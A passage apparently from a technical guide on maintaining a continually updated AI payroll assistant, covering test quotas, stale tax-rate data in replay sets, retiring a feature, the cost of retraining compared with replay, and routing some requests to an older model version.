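Court-ordered deductions make up one request in a thousand. The team gives them a quota in the replay store, their own limit in the release gate and 300 independent tests. A version that passes every test could still fail on about 1% of these requests, or one every ten months. If that is too many, a person should check each calculation. The harm figures are guesses, but this ability ranks first by a factor of twelve, so moderate errors would not change its rank.

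"Keep" and "remove" are not enough for the tax rates, because the 2025 rates are wrong for pay earned in 2026 but the assistant still needs them to correct a payslip from 2025. The head of tax compliance is responsible for the change, which is needed because new rates took effect on 1 January. The team writes tests for both years and removes stored examples that don't show a pay date, since these could teach the model to use the old rates for all pay. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* likewise suggests storing each learned rule with its evidence and the conditions under which it holds.

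The team can drop the file export. The product manager is responsible for the removal and records that the last customers have moved to another program. The team deletes the old tests and replay examples, but adds a test that checks whether the assistant declines the request instead of producing a broken file. If the export score later falls to zero, the team can confirm from the record that this was deliberate. A team can remove an unsafe behaviour the same way, with tests that fail if it returns.

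### Retraining on all the data

A team could instead retrain from scratch at intervals. Li and colleagues compared a model updated monthly with seven models trained from scratch, roughly one every two years. Training the seven models took 1.16 trillion tokens in total, while training the updated model took 440 billion, or 2.6 times less computation. With a fixed share of replay and a learning rate that fell over the years, the updated model nearly matched the retrained series on general web text. Results on particular subjects were more mixed.

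Researchers have tried giving every month seen so far an equal share of the training data. By the hundredth month, only 1% of the data was new, and the model learned recent text much less well. Replaying old data at a fixed share keeps the added computation predictable. For the same amount of new data, a 20% share adds 25% to the computation and a 50% share doubles it.

Retraining also requires the old data. When Cho and colleagues retrained their image classifier from scratch on the new images and the old ones they had stored, it reached 70.0% accuracy with 40% of the old data, compared with 71.6% for ordinary replay. With 60% of the old data, retraining reached 76.0% and replay 73.3%.

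A team that retrains a model on all its past data still has to decide what the model should keep. A payroll model retrained on every past example will relearn the outdated 2025 tax rates unless someone has removed those examples or labeled them with the year.

### Keeping the old version for some requests

The last alternative is to leave the old version running and send it the requests it handles better. This needs no training, but the team has to host two models and recognise which requests should go to the old one.

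Automatic routing can be unreliable, and it can also require a lot of computation. In the one case where Sheng and Lu found a clear gain, the old version had to write an answer to every request, and both versions then had to score that answer to produce the warning signal. The system used only a tenth of the old version's answers.

A fixed rule takes fewer resources when the team knows which category has failed. In the earlier example with 1,000 test items, sending the 50 time-zone questions to the old version would recover 40 correct answers and raise accuracy from 82% to 86%.

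The payroll team could also use the old version for court-ordered deductions while it repairs a faulty update. But the size of a deduction may depend on pay after tax, and if the old version dates from 2025, it will use outdated tax rates. The team would have to supply the current rates with each request or have a person do the calculation until the new version passes its tests.
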